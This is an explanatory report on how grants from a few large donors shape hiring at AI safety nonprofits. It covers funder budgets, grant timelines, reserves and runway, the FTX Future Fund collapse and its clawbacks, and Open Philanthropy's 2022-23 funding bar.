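# Philanthropic Funding Cycles and Hiring at AI Safety Nonprofits

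## How a grant becomes a job

AI safety nonprofits are charities and research groups that try to reduce the harm advanced AI systems could do, whether through misuse or because people lose control of them. Most sell little or nothing and pay their staff from grants, and a handful of very rich donors supply most of the grant money. The number of people they can employ therefore depends on how much money those donors have, how much they promise and how quickly their advisers approve grants. A change in a donor's wealth or plans can affect the number of jobs on offer months later.

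AI safety nonprofits do varied work. METR studies the most advanced AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Redwood Research and FAR.AI do technical research on making AI systems safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did mainly technical research until about 2022, but now focuses mostly on warning the public about superintelligence and on policy, including a draft international agreement. MATS trains new researchers. It began as a side project of a few people around Stanford, and its first grant, $250,000 in 2019, came from the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and has a few dozen full-time staff.

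Pay is usually the largest cost. MIRI (2025) projected spending of about $8.1 million for 2026, including $5.4 million, or two thirds, for people. METR's tax filing for 2024, available in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists $4.1 million in salaries out of $8.2 million in expenses. Staff actually accounted for more than half, because the US tax form lists benefits and payroll taxes separately. METR earned nothing from services that year. Contributions made up 99.7% of its $13.6 million in revenue, and investment income made up the rest. MIRI's two best-known figures published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025, but MIRI reports that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it brought in.

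### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder in the field. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Longview Philanthropy directs most of its funding by recommending grants to the major donors it advises. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which outside evaluators recommend projects. For years it ran them only for Jaan Tallinn, and since 2026 it has also run them for Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.

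The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was much smaller but mattered to newcomers because it made small grants to individuals and untested projects. It started in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and fund the causes that do the most good per dollar. Its managers closed it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that a new Transformative AI Fund with a similar scope has replaced it.

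Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform that also makes grants, gives these figures for AI safety as of November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own statement of what it is on track to commit |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimate, from over $130 million in grants it was finalizing in June |
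| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target in hiring materials it has since taken down |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A plan to give "up to" that sum across all its focus areas |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Its main 2026 round; three smaller rounds were still pending |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | An estimate; the new fund began with about $0.9 million |

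Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money appears in more than one row of its full list. For example, FAR.AI funds its own grant program with a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to its page *Grantmaking*, so anyone who adds FAR.AI's program to Open Philanthropy's counts the same $12 million twice. Some rows also share a donor. Moskovitz, for instance, is paying $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round.

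The totals also depend on what counts as part of the field. Manifund got its $409 million figure for Coefficient by adding up two public lists of grants, which leave out some very large ones. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, which covers technical safety, security and training people for the field. At least for Coefficient, the rise between 2025 and 2026 is too large to be caused by these problems alone, but the columns should not be summed.

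### From a fortune to a payment

Good Ventures has no staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS for *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz chose instead to build a separate research team that other donors could also use. That team became Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors.

The first step towards a job is the funder's budget for the year, which can change a lot after January. In a March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September, Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported that the year's commitments were on course to pass $1 billion, with $352 million committed in August alone. A nonprofit that had based its hiring plans on the March letter would have planned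 too few hires.

A grantmaker, either the organization that chooses which projects to fund or a staff member who does so, then has to meet the nonprofit. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists two ways this happens, passive and active grantmaking. In passive grantmaking, staff process the proposals they receive, while in active grantmaking they pitch work to people who could do it or help found a new organization. Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself and occasionally opens calls for proposals, which can close quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance stopped taking applications in January 2026 because the funder wanted more of its staff looking for gaps to fill and fewer reading applications.

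While that call was open, an applicant sent a short expression of interest and could expect an answer within three weeks. The applicant then sent a full proposal and waited up to three more weeks. After that, a grantmaker began the investigation, studying the plan, the budget and the likely results. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigation usually takes one to three months, with about 20 hours of work for the applicant, and four to six months for complex or multi-year grants. Senior staff take another week or two to approve the grant conditionally. An outside partner, such as Good Ventures or a community foundation, then makes its legal checks and pays. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for a US nonprofit and 40 days for one abroad.

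The upper ends of these ranges add up to about five and a half months for an ordinary grant to a US nonprofit and more than eight for a complex one. Coefficient has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient still names staff time as the main limit on its work, so a nonprofit may wait because nobody is free to read its plan.

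According to SFF (2026), a round takes six to eight months from launch to the announcement of its recommendations. Payment usually follows within about 20 business days, but can take one to three months longer if the money comes from a donor-advised fund, an account that holds a donor's irrevocable gift until charities are chosen to receive it. The whole wait can last seven months to a year. To shorten it, SFF also offers "speculation grants", which individual reviewers can approve between rounds, often within a month.

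A commitment is money a funder has promised, while a disbursement is money it has paid. Coefficient's commitments carry little risk, since it ends up paying over 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves. At other funders, the gap between commitments and disbursements can be wide. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) reports a March 2026 pledge that covers all the foundation's programs, most of which are unrelated to AI safety. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) traces the money to the company's restructuring the previous fall. By late September, the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy that Manifund relays. The foundation's one-year goal of $1 billion counts agreements it has approved, whether or not it has paid them.

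Some commitments also carry conditions. SFF promised MIRI $1.6 million in 2025, but only to the extent that other donors matched it by December 31. SFF (2025) offers matching pledges to spread its grantees' funding over more donors, and applicants who accept one get a better score in the round. The nonprofit, however, cannot know how much of the grant it will receive until its fundraiser ends. SFF can also withdraw a recommendation, as it did in October 2026 with one it had published three days earlier, after objecting to the recipient's public statements.

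### What different grants can pay for

Salaries must be paid every month for years, so the length of a grant matters to an employer nearly as much as its size. When Coefficient funds an AI governance group for the first time, it typically prefers to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider more once it has seen results. Established groups get longer terms. In 2026 its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. A multi-year grant may arrive in one payment or in instalments, and paying in instalments can slow the paperwork.

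A nonprofit with a one-year grant may have to start on the renewal about as soon as its new employee has settled in. Coefficient Giving treats a renewal as a new investigation, though sometimes a quicker one. Its *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* gives the most detailed account of the process, though for a different field. In that program, the standard grant lasts two years, and the funder aims to begin the renewal at least three months before the grant ends. If it decides not to renew, it often funds one more year at the same level, but does not guarantee this. Under such terms, an employer that hires a researcher six months into a grant has funding for 18 months of pay, and may not learn whether the funding will continue until the last few of those months.

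Grants also differ in what the money may buy. General support is unrestricted: the nonprofit can spend it on whatever it thinks best, including a post nobody had thought of when it applied. Coefficient sets a higher standard for this kind and wants a record of success in the same line of work. A restricted grant pays for a named project. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* spells out several consequences for hiring:

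- Costs from before the grant's official start date do not count towards it, so an organization that hires early pays those salaries from its own reserves.
- Unspent money goes back at the end unless Coefficient agrees to an extension. If a post stays empty for too long, the nonprofit can lose the money for it.
- Outside universities, Coefficient typically limits indirect costs to 15% of direct costs, which leaves little for staff in finance, operations or recruitment.

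Two nonprofits with the same amount of money may be able to offer quite different numbers of jobs. If most of one nonprofit's money is restricted, it can have ample funding for one team and still be unable to replace a departing accountant.

### From the budget to the hire

Once managers know roughly what they will receive, they write a budget, the board or the director approves posts within it, and the organization advertises, interviews and makes offers. In practice these steps overlap with fundraising. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes one such overlap. Forethought, which studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, had advertised research posts in October 2025 and was still assessing applicants when it asked for money. Its baseline budget for 2026 was $4.1 million, for the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff, and its expansion budget was $5.1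 million, for about 16. It expected to hire at least three researchers, and possibly more, depending partly on what donors gave. Coefficient and Longview had both endorsed it and were recommending it to donors in their networks, which helps with fundraising but does not itself fund salaries.

An organization may advertise posts before the money for all of them has arrived, and hiring takes time even after a large grant. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments secured during 2025 and describes the resulting expansion of FAR.AI's research as still to come. Coefficient favors spending sooner because organizations need time to hire and plan, so it values a dollar today above one that arrives in two years.

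### Runway and the hiring freeze

What ties all this to a decision about one post is runway, the number of months an organization can keep paying its costs from the money it counts on. The arithmetic is short:

runway in months = 12 × money counted on ÷ yearly spending

A hypothetical nonprofit with 20 staff spends $5 million a year. It has $5 million in the bank, and a funder has promised it another $5 million. It wants to hire five more people at a full cost of $200,000 each, which would raise its annual spending to $6 million.

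| Money counted on | 20 staff, $5 million a year | 25 staff, $6 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance plus promise: $10 million | 24 months | 20 months |
| Bank balance only: $5 million | 12 months | 10 months |

While the organization still expects the promised money, the five hires look safe because they shorten its runway by only four months. If the money never arrives, as happened with grants promised by the FTX Future Fund in 2022, the organization has 12 months of runway without the new staff and 10 with them.

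Suppose the board requires the organization to keep 12 months of spending in reserve. On the day the promise fails, it has exactly that much. A single hire would raise annual spending to $5.2 million and cut the runway to about eleven and a half months, so the rule forbids even one new post. A month later, with nobody hired, the runway is down to 11 months, and the director probably won't replace anyone who resigns either.

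Yet the organization still has most of a year's pay in the bank for its current staff, and an ordinary application takes less than half a year on the timetable above. Dismissing people would mean paying severance and losing experience, and would be hard to undo if a new grant came through. It therefore makes sense to stop hiring, apply elsewhere, and dismiss people only if the applications fail. Outsiders may notice only that the five jobs are never advertised.

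Real organizations keep such reserve targets, though not always as strictly. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a small research group, sought $400,000 to add staff in 2026 while keeping 12 months of reserves. MIRI aims for two years of reserves. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more, enough for 15 months at its projected annual budget of $8 million. It kept hiring but could not say whether it would add one or two communications staff or many more.

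## What the FTX Future Fund collapse did to hiring

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and stopped paying grants that November, when the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's founder had supplied most of the fund's money. The fund's collapse showed the difference between four kinds of money that nonprofits can easily confuse when they budget for hiring: a donor's fortune on paper, a grant promised but not paid, cash the recipient can keep, and cash the recipient may lose to a clawback. A clawback is a legal demand, usually in a bankruptcy, to return money already paid.

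### A fortune without an endowment

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX and owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. The Future Fund was part of FTX's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year but did not disclose an endowment.

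Bankman-Fried had not set up an endowment for the Future Fund. In October 2022 he told The New York Times that he paid for his giving as he went, because he was "not liquid enough" for an endowment to make sense. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) presents the remark as an unheeded warning. Much of his wealth was in FTX itself and in crypto tokens whose price depended on confidence in FTX, so the fund could pay a grant only if he could still raise the cash when payment was due.

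Even so, many in the effective altruism movement planned around Bankman-Fried's fortune. In May 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in the movement and a member of the Future Fund's team, put it at $24 billion and wrote that Bankman-Fried intended to give away essentially all of it. He added that crypto assets were volatile and hard to value. Some expected the Future Fund to supply as much as 40% of that year's longtermist grants, funders' term at the time for grants on AI risk, biosecurity and growing the movement.

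The fund promised grants far faster than other funders did. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes an open call that drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, of which the fund accepted 69. The fund also gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. It usually approved a regrantor's choice within 72 hours, while the same step at Open Philanthropy usually took months. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and recommended a grant. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity instead.

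In early November, the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet depended heavily on FTT, a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. On November 10, the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many it had committed to. Howcroft dates the resignation to November 11, but *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), published that morning, places it on Thursday the 10th. FTX filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. Bankman-Fried's fortune, $26 billion in March, had fallen close to zero, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

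### How much of the money went to AI safety

Published totals for the fund range from $132 million to more than $190 million, largely because they come from different dates. The June update lists 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, plus about $25 million in grants the fund was likely to make soon. Together these come to about $157 million, close to the $160 million often quoted for the fund's commitments. Inside Philanthropy's figure of over $190 million dates from November. The June total includes some investments in companies and does not separate money paid from money promised, so it does not show how much grantees were still waiting for when the fund failed.

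Artificial intelligence accounted for 76 of the 262 grants but only $20 million, or about 15% of the money. The average AI grant was about $260,000, less than half the average for the fund's other areas. Regrantors made 60 of the 76. A few AI grants were large, such as $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, and $1.5 million for the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine and his students and collaborators. Among the smaller grants, Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and more than 20 university students received $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly in AI safety. Many of the people exposed to the fund's failure therefore had no employer with reserves to keep paying them.

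*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a much larger figure, a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organizations. Of that, $500 million was an investment in the company Anthropic. The same item puts the Future Fund's money for AI safety at $30 million. AI safety nonprofits and independent researchers therefore probably had between $20 million and $30 million at stake, part of which the fund had already paid.

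### Promises that the fund never paid

Korbinian Kettnaker, whom Howcroft interviewed, is the best-documented case of someone losing an unpaid grant. The fund had awarded him $158,000 for a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. He started in October 2022, before the money had arrived, and expected it in time for his first bill at the end of the term. After the collapse, his college gave him until January 31 to find about £27,000 a year for fees and £18,000 a year to live on. He found no funding, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on February 1.

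Kettnaker was a student, but he had made the same mistake as a nonprofit that lets someone start work once a funder approves a grant. Several of the fund's larger grants were for particular posts. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, was to use $1.2 million to hire several key staff, and the Federation of American Scientists was to use $1 million to support a researcher and an assistant working on AI policy and high-skill immigration for three years. If the funder pays such a grant in instalments and fails after the first, the employer still has the staff but has lost the grant money for their later years.

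The Center for AI Safety, which does research and trains newcomers, lost funding for a competition because of the collapse. Oliver Z, a staff member, confirmed this on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Potential entrants lost a chance at a prize and perhaps a way into the field, but this isn't evidence that a job was lost.

Estimates of how many others lost money are less reliable. An unnamed recipient told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had grants of $10,000 to $50,000, judging by the numbers in online groups. This is hearsay and looks high, since the fund's June count lists only 119 grants below $50,000 for all purposes. Howcroft's tally from the fund's website is more reliable. It shows that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had won more than $100,000 each, and that university projects had won over $13 million in total.

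### Cash that had to go back

Grantees that had already received their money risked having to return it. Howcroft explains that under US bankruptcy law, payments made within 90 days of a bankruptcy filing can be clawed back. For FTX, that period began in mid-August 2022. The law also allows a bankrupt company's estate, the managers and lawyers who recover money for its creditors, to challenge some earlier transfers. FTX's estate asked GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, for $1.5 million that GiveWell had passed on by May 2022, about six months before the bankruptcy.

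In February 2023, FTX's new managers asked recipients of FTX payments to return the money by the end of the month and threatened legal action. About a dozen grantees contacted the lawyer Mark Felger, who told Howcroft that April that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. Many intended to wait. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring claims, and an organization that set its grant aside for that long could not use it to pay anyone.

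The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems act in line with human interests, set its FTX money aside at once. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that its $1.25 million grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It returned the money in 2024, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC could afford this because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy granted it the same amount over two years, though the grant description does not mention FTX. ARC considered the moral question harder for groups that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

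The Center for AI Safety had received much more. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that on October 25, 2023, the estate asked a Delaware court for permission to subpoena the center about at least $6.5 million from FTX. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*, the money arrived between May and September 2022, and the estate said in its filing that the center had rejected its requests. The motion sought documents and information about the payments and did not itself demand repayment, but a group facing such an inquiry has to pay lawyers and may hesitate to commit its reserves to new salaries.

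Several organizations settled:

- Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the career advice group 80,000 Hours, paid $26,786,503. That was all the money its British and American entities had received from FTX in 2022, according to an announcement by Zachary Robinson that habryka, in *habryka’s quick takes*, summarizes.
- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, or BERI, returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings.
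- GiveWell and the intermediary that had passed it the $1.5 million agreed to repay half each, less costs. GiveWell's share came to $625,000, which it paid in May 2024.

GiveWell had already given the original grant away, so it paid the estate from unrestricted funds, which a nonprofit could otherwise spend on any position. A clawback can therefore cause job losses on a team that FTX never funded.

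The estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest, according to the independent examiner's account quoted in *FTX Examiner Report* (2024), an EA Forum post by a user called Molly. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, and the lawyers had concluded that recovering the smallest donations would probably cost more than it brought in. But Molly knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received demand letters, and could not tell what cutoff the lawyers used. Even someone with a small grant could not be sure of keeping it until the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that grantees were then probably safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement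 to extend the deadline.

### Posts that never opened

The clearest record of a hiring pause comes from Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on several causes, including AI. *Rethink Priorities' Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* (Rowe, Wildeford and Davis, 2022), published on November 23, said that the organization planned no layoffs or pay cuts. But it had mostly paused further hiring on three teams (General Longtermism, Special Projects and Surveys) because they had partly built their strategies on FTX funding. It had meant to open some longtermist research posts in December and now expected to open them later in 2023. It went ahead with one search already under way, for staff to take on and administer outside projects.

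Rethink Priorities' review of its General Longtermism team's year, written by the team's manager, Linch Zhang, reports that the team had seven people and enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023. The team was not hiring despite having a year of runway, so a lack of available money does not explain this pause.

The team's main task had been to find and develop "megaprojects", efforts to reduce existential risk that could each use hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Zhang roughly estimated that the money available to effective altruism had fallen by three quarters since the start of 2022, because of FTX's collapse and a fall in technology shares. Few donors could now pay for a megaproject, so research into them was worth less. Zhang was still considering several new directions, including a merger with the group's AI governance team, so the team could not yet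 know what kind of researcher it needed.

Rethink Priorities had also prepared for a loss of crypto funding. In its forecasts, it had always treated pledges from crypto donors as less reliable than others, and in August 2022 it ran an exercise on what it would do if FTX's money disappeared. Its leaders wrote that they had no inside knowledge and chose the scenario because the funding was large and crypto projects often fail. This caution probably helps explain why the group cut planned positions and kept its existing staff.

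Organizations that had never taken FTX money also had reason to slow hiring, because former Future Fund grantees would now be applying to the same few remaining donors. On the day of the resignations, Karnofsky (2022) warned in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy would have to fund a lower share of the proposals it considered, and announced a pause in most new longtermist commitments. A nonprofit whose grant was about to run out could not tell whether the grant would be renewed. The evidence for this group is mostly funders' warnings, though, and it is hard to find named organizations without FTX money that publicly announced a hiring freeze.

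Some hiring continued. Ten days after the bankruptcy, the head of Rational Animations, an animated video group, invited affected grantees to apply for contract work in roles including scriptwriter, fact-checker and illustrator, and mentioned that the group had funding until at least about March. An employer with about four months of assured funding can more safely offer a contract than a permanent job.

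### Why withdrawn offers are hard to find

Documented cases of AI safety groups withdrawing job offers because of FTX are even scarcer. Rethink Priorities announced a hiring pause but did not mention any withdrawn offers. Howcroft's reporting covers lost grants. Neither these accounts nor the settlements described above include a first-hand report from someone who accepted a job at an AI safety nonprofit and lost it before starting. This may well have happened to some people, but we can't estimate how many from public sources.

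Such events leave few records. If an employer never advertises a job, there are no applicants to complain. A candidate who loses an informal offer in a small field has little to gain from embarrassing a possible future employer, and the employer has no reason to publicize the loss. People also feared the FTX estate's lawyers. A member of one organization used a throwaway account to publish *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible*, a 2024 post about recovering some returned money, to avoid provoking the estate's law firm. One grantee who was trying to return more than $150,000 spoke to Howcroft only on condition of anonymity.

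The way the fund gave out money also hid some losses. It often paid people directly to research or retrain, and someone who loses such a grant has lost a year's income but would not call it a rescinded job offer. Regrantors had instructions to keep their role secret. Zhang, a regrantor who had recommended 16 grants to 10 people and groups, disclosed this only after the collapse and expressed regret at having caused "large work/life changes" for some recipients. Zhang did not say how many of them lost their income.

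### Emergency support

According to the EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*, Nonlinear, a small AI safety group, announced emergency funding on November 13, two days after the bankruptcy. A small round of AI safety grants followed on the 14th, and Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees on the 16th.

Two readers commenting on Karnofsky's announcement disagreed about how far other donors should go in rescuing these projects. Jakob wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more for a year or so, as an insurer of last resort. He argued that the projects had already started, that trusted people had vetted them, and that future founders would take fewer risks if they saw this group abandoned. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had approved its grants when money was plentiful, so some projects might not deserve support now that it was scarce. He suggested grants of about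 three months to help people move on.

The Future Fund's own figures partly support both of them. Its staff estimated in June that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantors. The staff might not have chosen the projects that received the other fifth of the money.

As part of its response, Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to support career transitions for individual grantees affected by the collapse, which came close to Ozden's idea. The sum is less than five times what Kettnaker alone had lost, but it understates the whole rescue because it excludes money that organizations received through the same call. It also covers grantees in all of the Future Fund's areas, not only AI.

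On November 21, 2022, High Impact Professionals, which helps people move into charitable work, invited affected grantees looking for new jobs to join a directory that it would share with employers (*A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees*, 2022). When asked the following April how many people it had placed, the group said it did not know. It had sent the list to many interested organizations but had not heard back about the results, and a proper survey would be costly. Several of the likely employers had slowed their hiring by then, which would have limited how much the directory could help.

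### The loss of small donors

The collapse may also have driven away donors unconnected to FTX. The best evidence comes from EA Funds, a platform through which ordinary supporters give to several causes, including AI safety through the Long-Term Future Fund. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, found that the platform's number of monthly donors had grown year on year in every month since 2017, until growth stopped in December 2022. The number was about 10% lower than a year earlier at the start of 2023, and about 20% lower by September.

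The timing of the drop in giving makes a link with FTX plausible. In the five years before 2022, December brought an average of 36% more donors than November, as people gave at the end of the year. In 2022 it brought 6% more. Donation totals fell too, with EA Funds taking in 23% less in the first nine months of 2023 than in the same months of 2022. That was despite an unusually good September, when the Long-Term Future Fund alone received $875,000, compared with $1.3 million in the previous eight months combined. A drop in the Long-Term Future Fund's income mattered most to newcomers looking for their first paid work in the field.

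Causes other than FTX may also have contributed. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, thought the review overstated the damage but agreed that it was real. He noted that large donations had already shrunk in early 2022 as share and crypto prices fell. His group had also paused its year-end campaigns on instructions from the board of Effective Ventures, its parent charity, which was handling the legal response to the collapse. Some donors may therefore have stayed away because the group had not asked them to give.

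Bella, who worked on outreach at 80,000 Hours, noted that growth had been unusually fast in late 2022, so some decline was to be expected. Several of her organization's measures had dipped in early 2023 and recovered by the third quarter. Another reader, Jason, argued that even flat numbers would have been a bad sign, because public interest in the risks of AI grew sharply in 2023 and a movement concerned with those risks should have gained supporters.

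AnonymousEAForumAccount left the question of causes open because the data did not distinguish the effects of lost funding from those of lost trust in the movement's ideas or leaders. The distinction matters to a nonprofit planning its next budget because a new large donor can replace lost money fairly quickly, but supporters who no longer trust the movement may not return when its finances recover.

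## How a dominant funder's threshold decides which jobs exist

A funder's budget is the amount it plans to give in a year. Its funding bar is the lowest value for money it will accept in a grant. The bar tends to rise when the budget shrinks, but it can rise while the budget grows if the number of good applicants grows faster.

Suppose a funder gives $1 million to each of ten nonprofits. The next year ten more groups apply, just as good on average as the first ten, and the funder raises its budget to $12 million. If it funds the best 12 of the 20, about six of the original ten will keep their grants. Giving has risen by a fifth and the field can employ more people, but about four nonprofits have lost their grants without doing any worse than before.

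### The pause of November 2022

Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments on November 10, 2022, the day the Future Fund's team resigned. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) repeats the reasons for the pause and explains how it ended. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, had expected FTX's former grantees to apply to it for money. Open Philanthropy's capital had also shrunk, partly because shares of Meta, which Moskovitz cofounded, had fallen. Meanwhile, the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's rate of spending were both growing.

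Only the fall in capital reduced the money available. Berger (2024) reports in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022 and had recovered half of that loss by March 2024. Even so, Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. It could give more despite the loss because it had been spending a small share of its assets.

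During the pause, Open Philanthropy kept making time-sensitive grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear whatever bar it chose. It also promised to honor existing commitments and to protect its core grantees from serious disruption. Its calls for applications stayed open, but most new applications had to wait. An established grantee could therefore expect to keep its staff, while a group with no history at Open Philanthropy usually had to wait for a decision.

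The pause stopped applying around the end of December, after about seven weeks, but Karnofsky did not announce this until January 30. An applicant who relied on public announcements might have delayed hiring a month longer than necessary.

### Ranking 18 months of grants

To choose a new funding bar, Open Philanthropy looked at what it had already funded. The leader of each grantmaking team ranked nearly all the grants the team had made over the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders, and added some grants made by funders associated with FTX.

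Open Philanthropy ranked one grant above another if it would choose that grant when it could make only one of the two. Staff judged this from rough impact estimates and intuition. They sometimes split a grant into parts, because the first $1 million given to a project might achieve much more than the next. A nonprofit's existing team could therefore meet the funding threshold while the new posts it wanted did not.

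Staff then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They compared these totals with a level of spending that Open Philanthropy could sustain for decades. They agreed, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant did not take too long to investigate.

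About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted over the 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have cleared the new bar, and he stressed that the other 45% had not been bad grants. Despite the higher bar, he expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise in the coming years.

These percentages measure dollars, so they do not show how many employers were at risk. Commenting on the announcement, Haydn Belfield counted 142 published longtermist grants from the period, worth about $235 million. The ten largest made up more than half the money. One of them, $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, was larger than the 40 smallest grants combined. If that grant was above the bar, dozens of small nonprofits could have been below it with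 little effect on the 55%.

### How long the money should last

The sustainable level of spending came from a standard formula for annuities. A fund that earns a return of r a year and pays out the same amount at the end of each year will last exactly n years if its capital today equals the present value of all the payments. A payment of S due in t years has a present value of S ÷ (1 + r)^t. Adding these up for n years and rearranging gives the share of the initial capital that the fund can spend each year:

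yearly spending ÷ initial capital = r ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^n)

Karnofsky assumed a return of 5% a year after inflation. Over 20 years, (1.05)^20 is about 2.65, so the share is 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.377), or about 8%. Over 50 years it is about 5.5%.

| Years until the money runs out | Share of initial capital spent each year | Yearly spending from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% | $231 million |
| 10 | 13.0% | $130 million |
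| 20 | 8.0% | $80 million |
| 50 | 5.5% | $55 million |

Spending the money over 50 years instead of 20 lowers yearly spending by only about a third, because investment returns pay for most of the later grants, so Karnofsky did not think the choice mattered much. He set the bar so that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate, which implies that Open Philanthropy began by spending around 4% a year of the capital it had set aside for longtermist work. At a 5% return, that capital would have kept growing. Karnofsky left room for spending to grow because he expected good giving opportunities to grow faster than capital for the next few years.

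One reader, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, thought this too cautious. Many people in the field expected AI to transform the world much sooner than in 20 years, so Cirstea asked whether Open Philanthropy should plan to spend at least its AI money within five to ten years. By the formula, that would mean spending roughly three to six times as much each year as at the 4% rate, which would have paid for many more jobs in 2023. Karnofsky answered that extra capital might be especially useful shortly before such a transformation, when it would be clearer what to do, and that even a 10% to 25% chance of a longer wait was some reason to keep money back. He added that, regardless of forecasts, Open Philanthropy had looked over the ranked list and did not think the grants just below its bar were strong enough to justify spending that fast.

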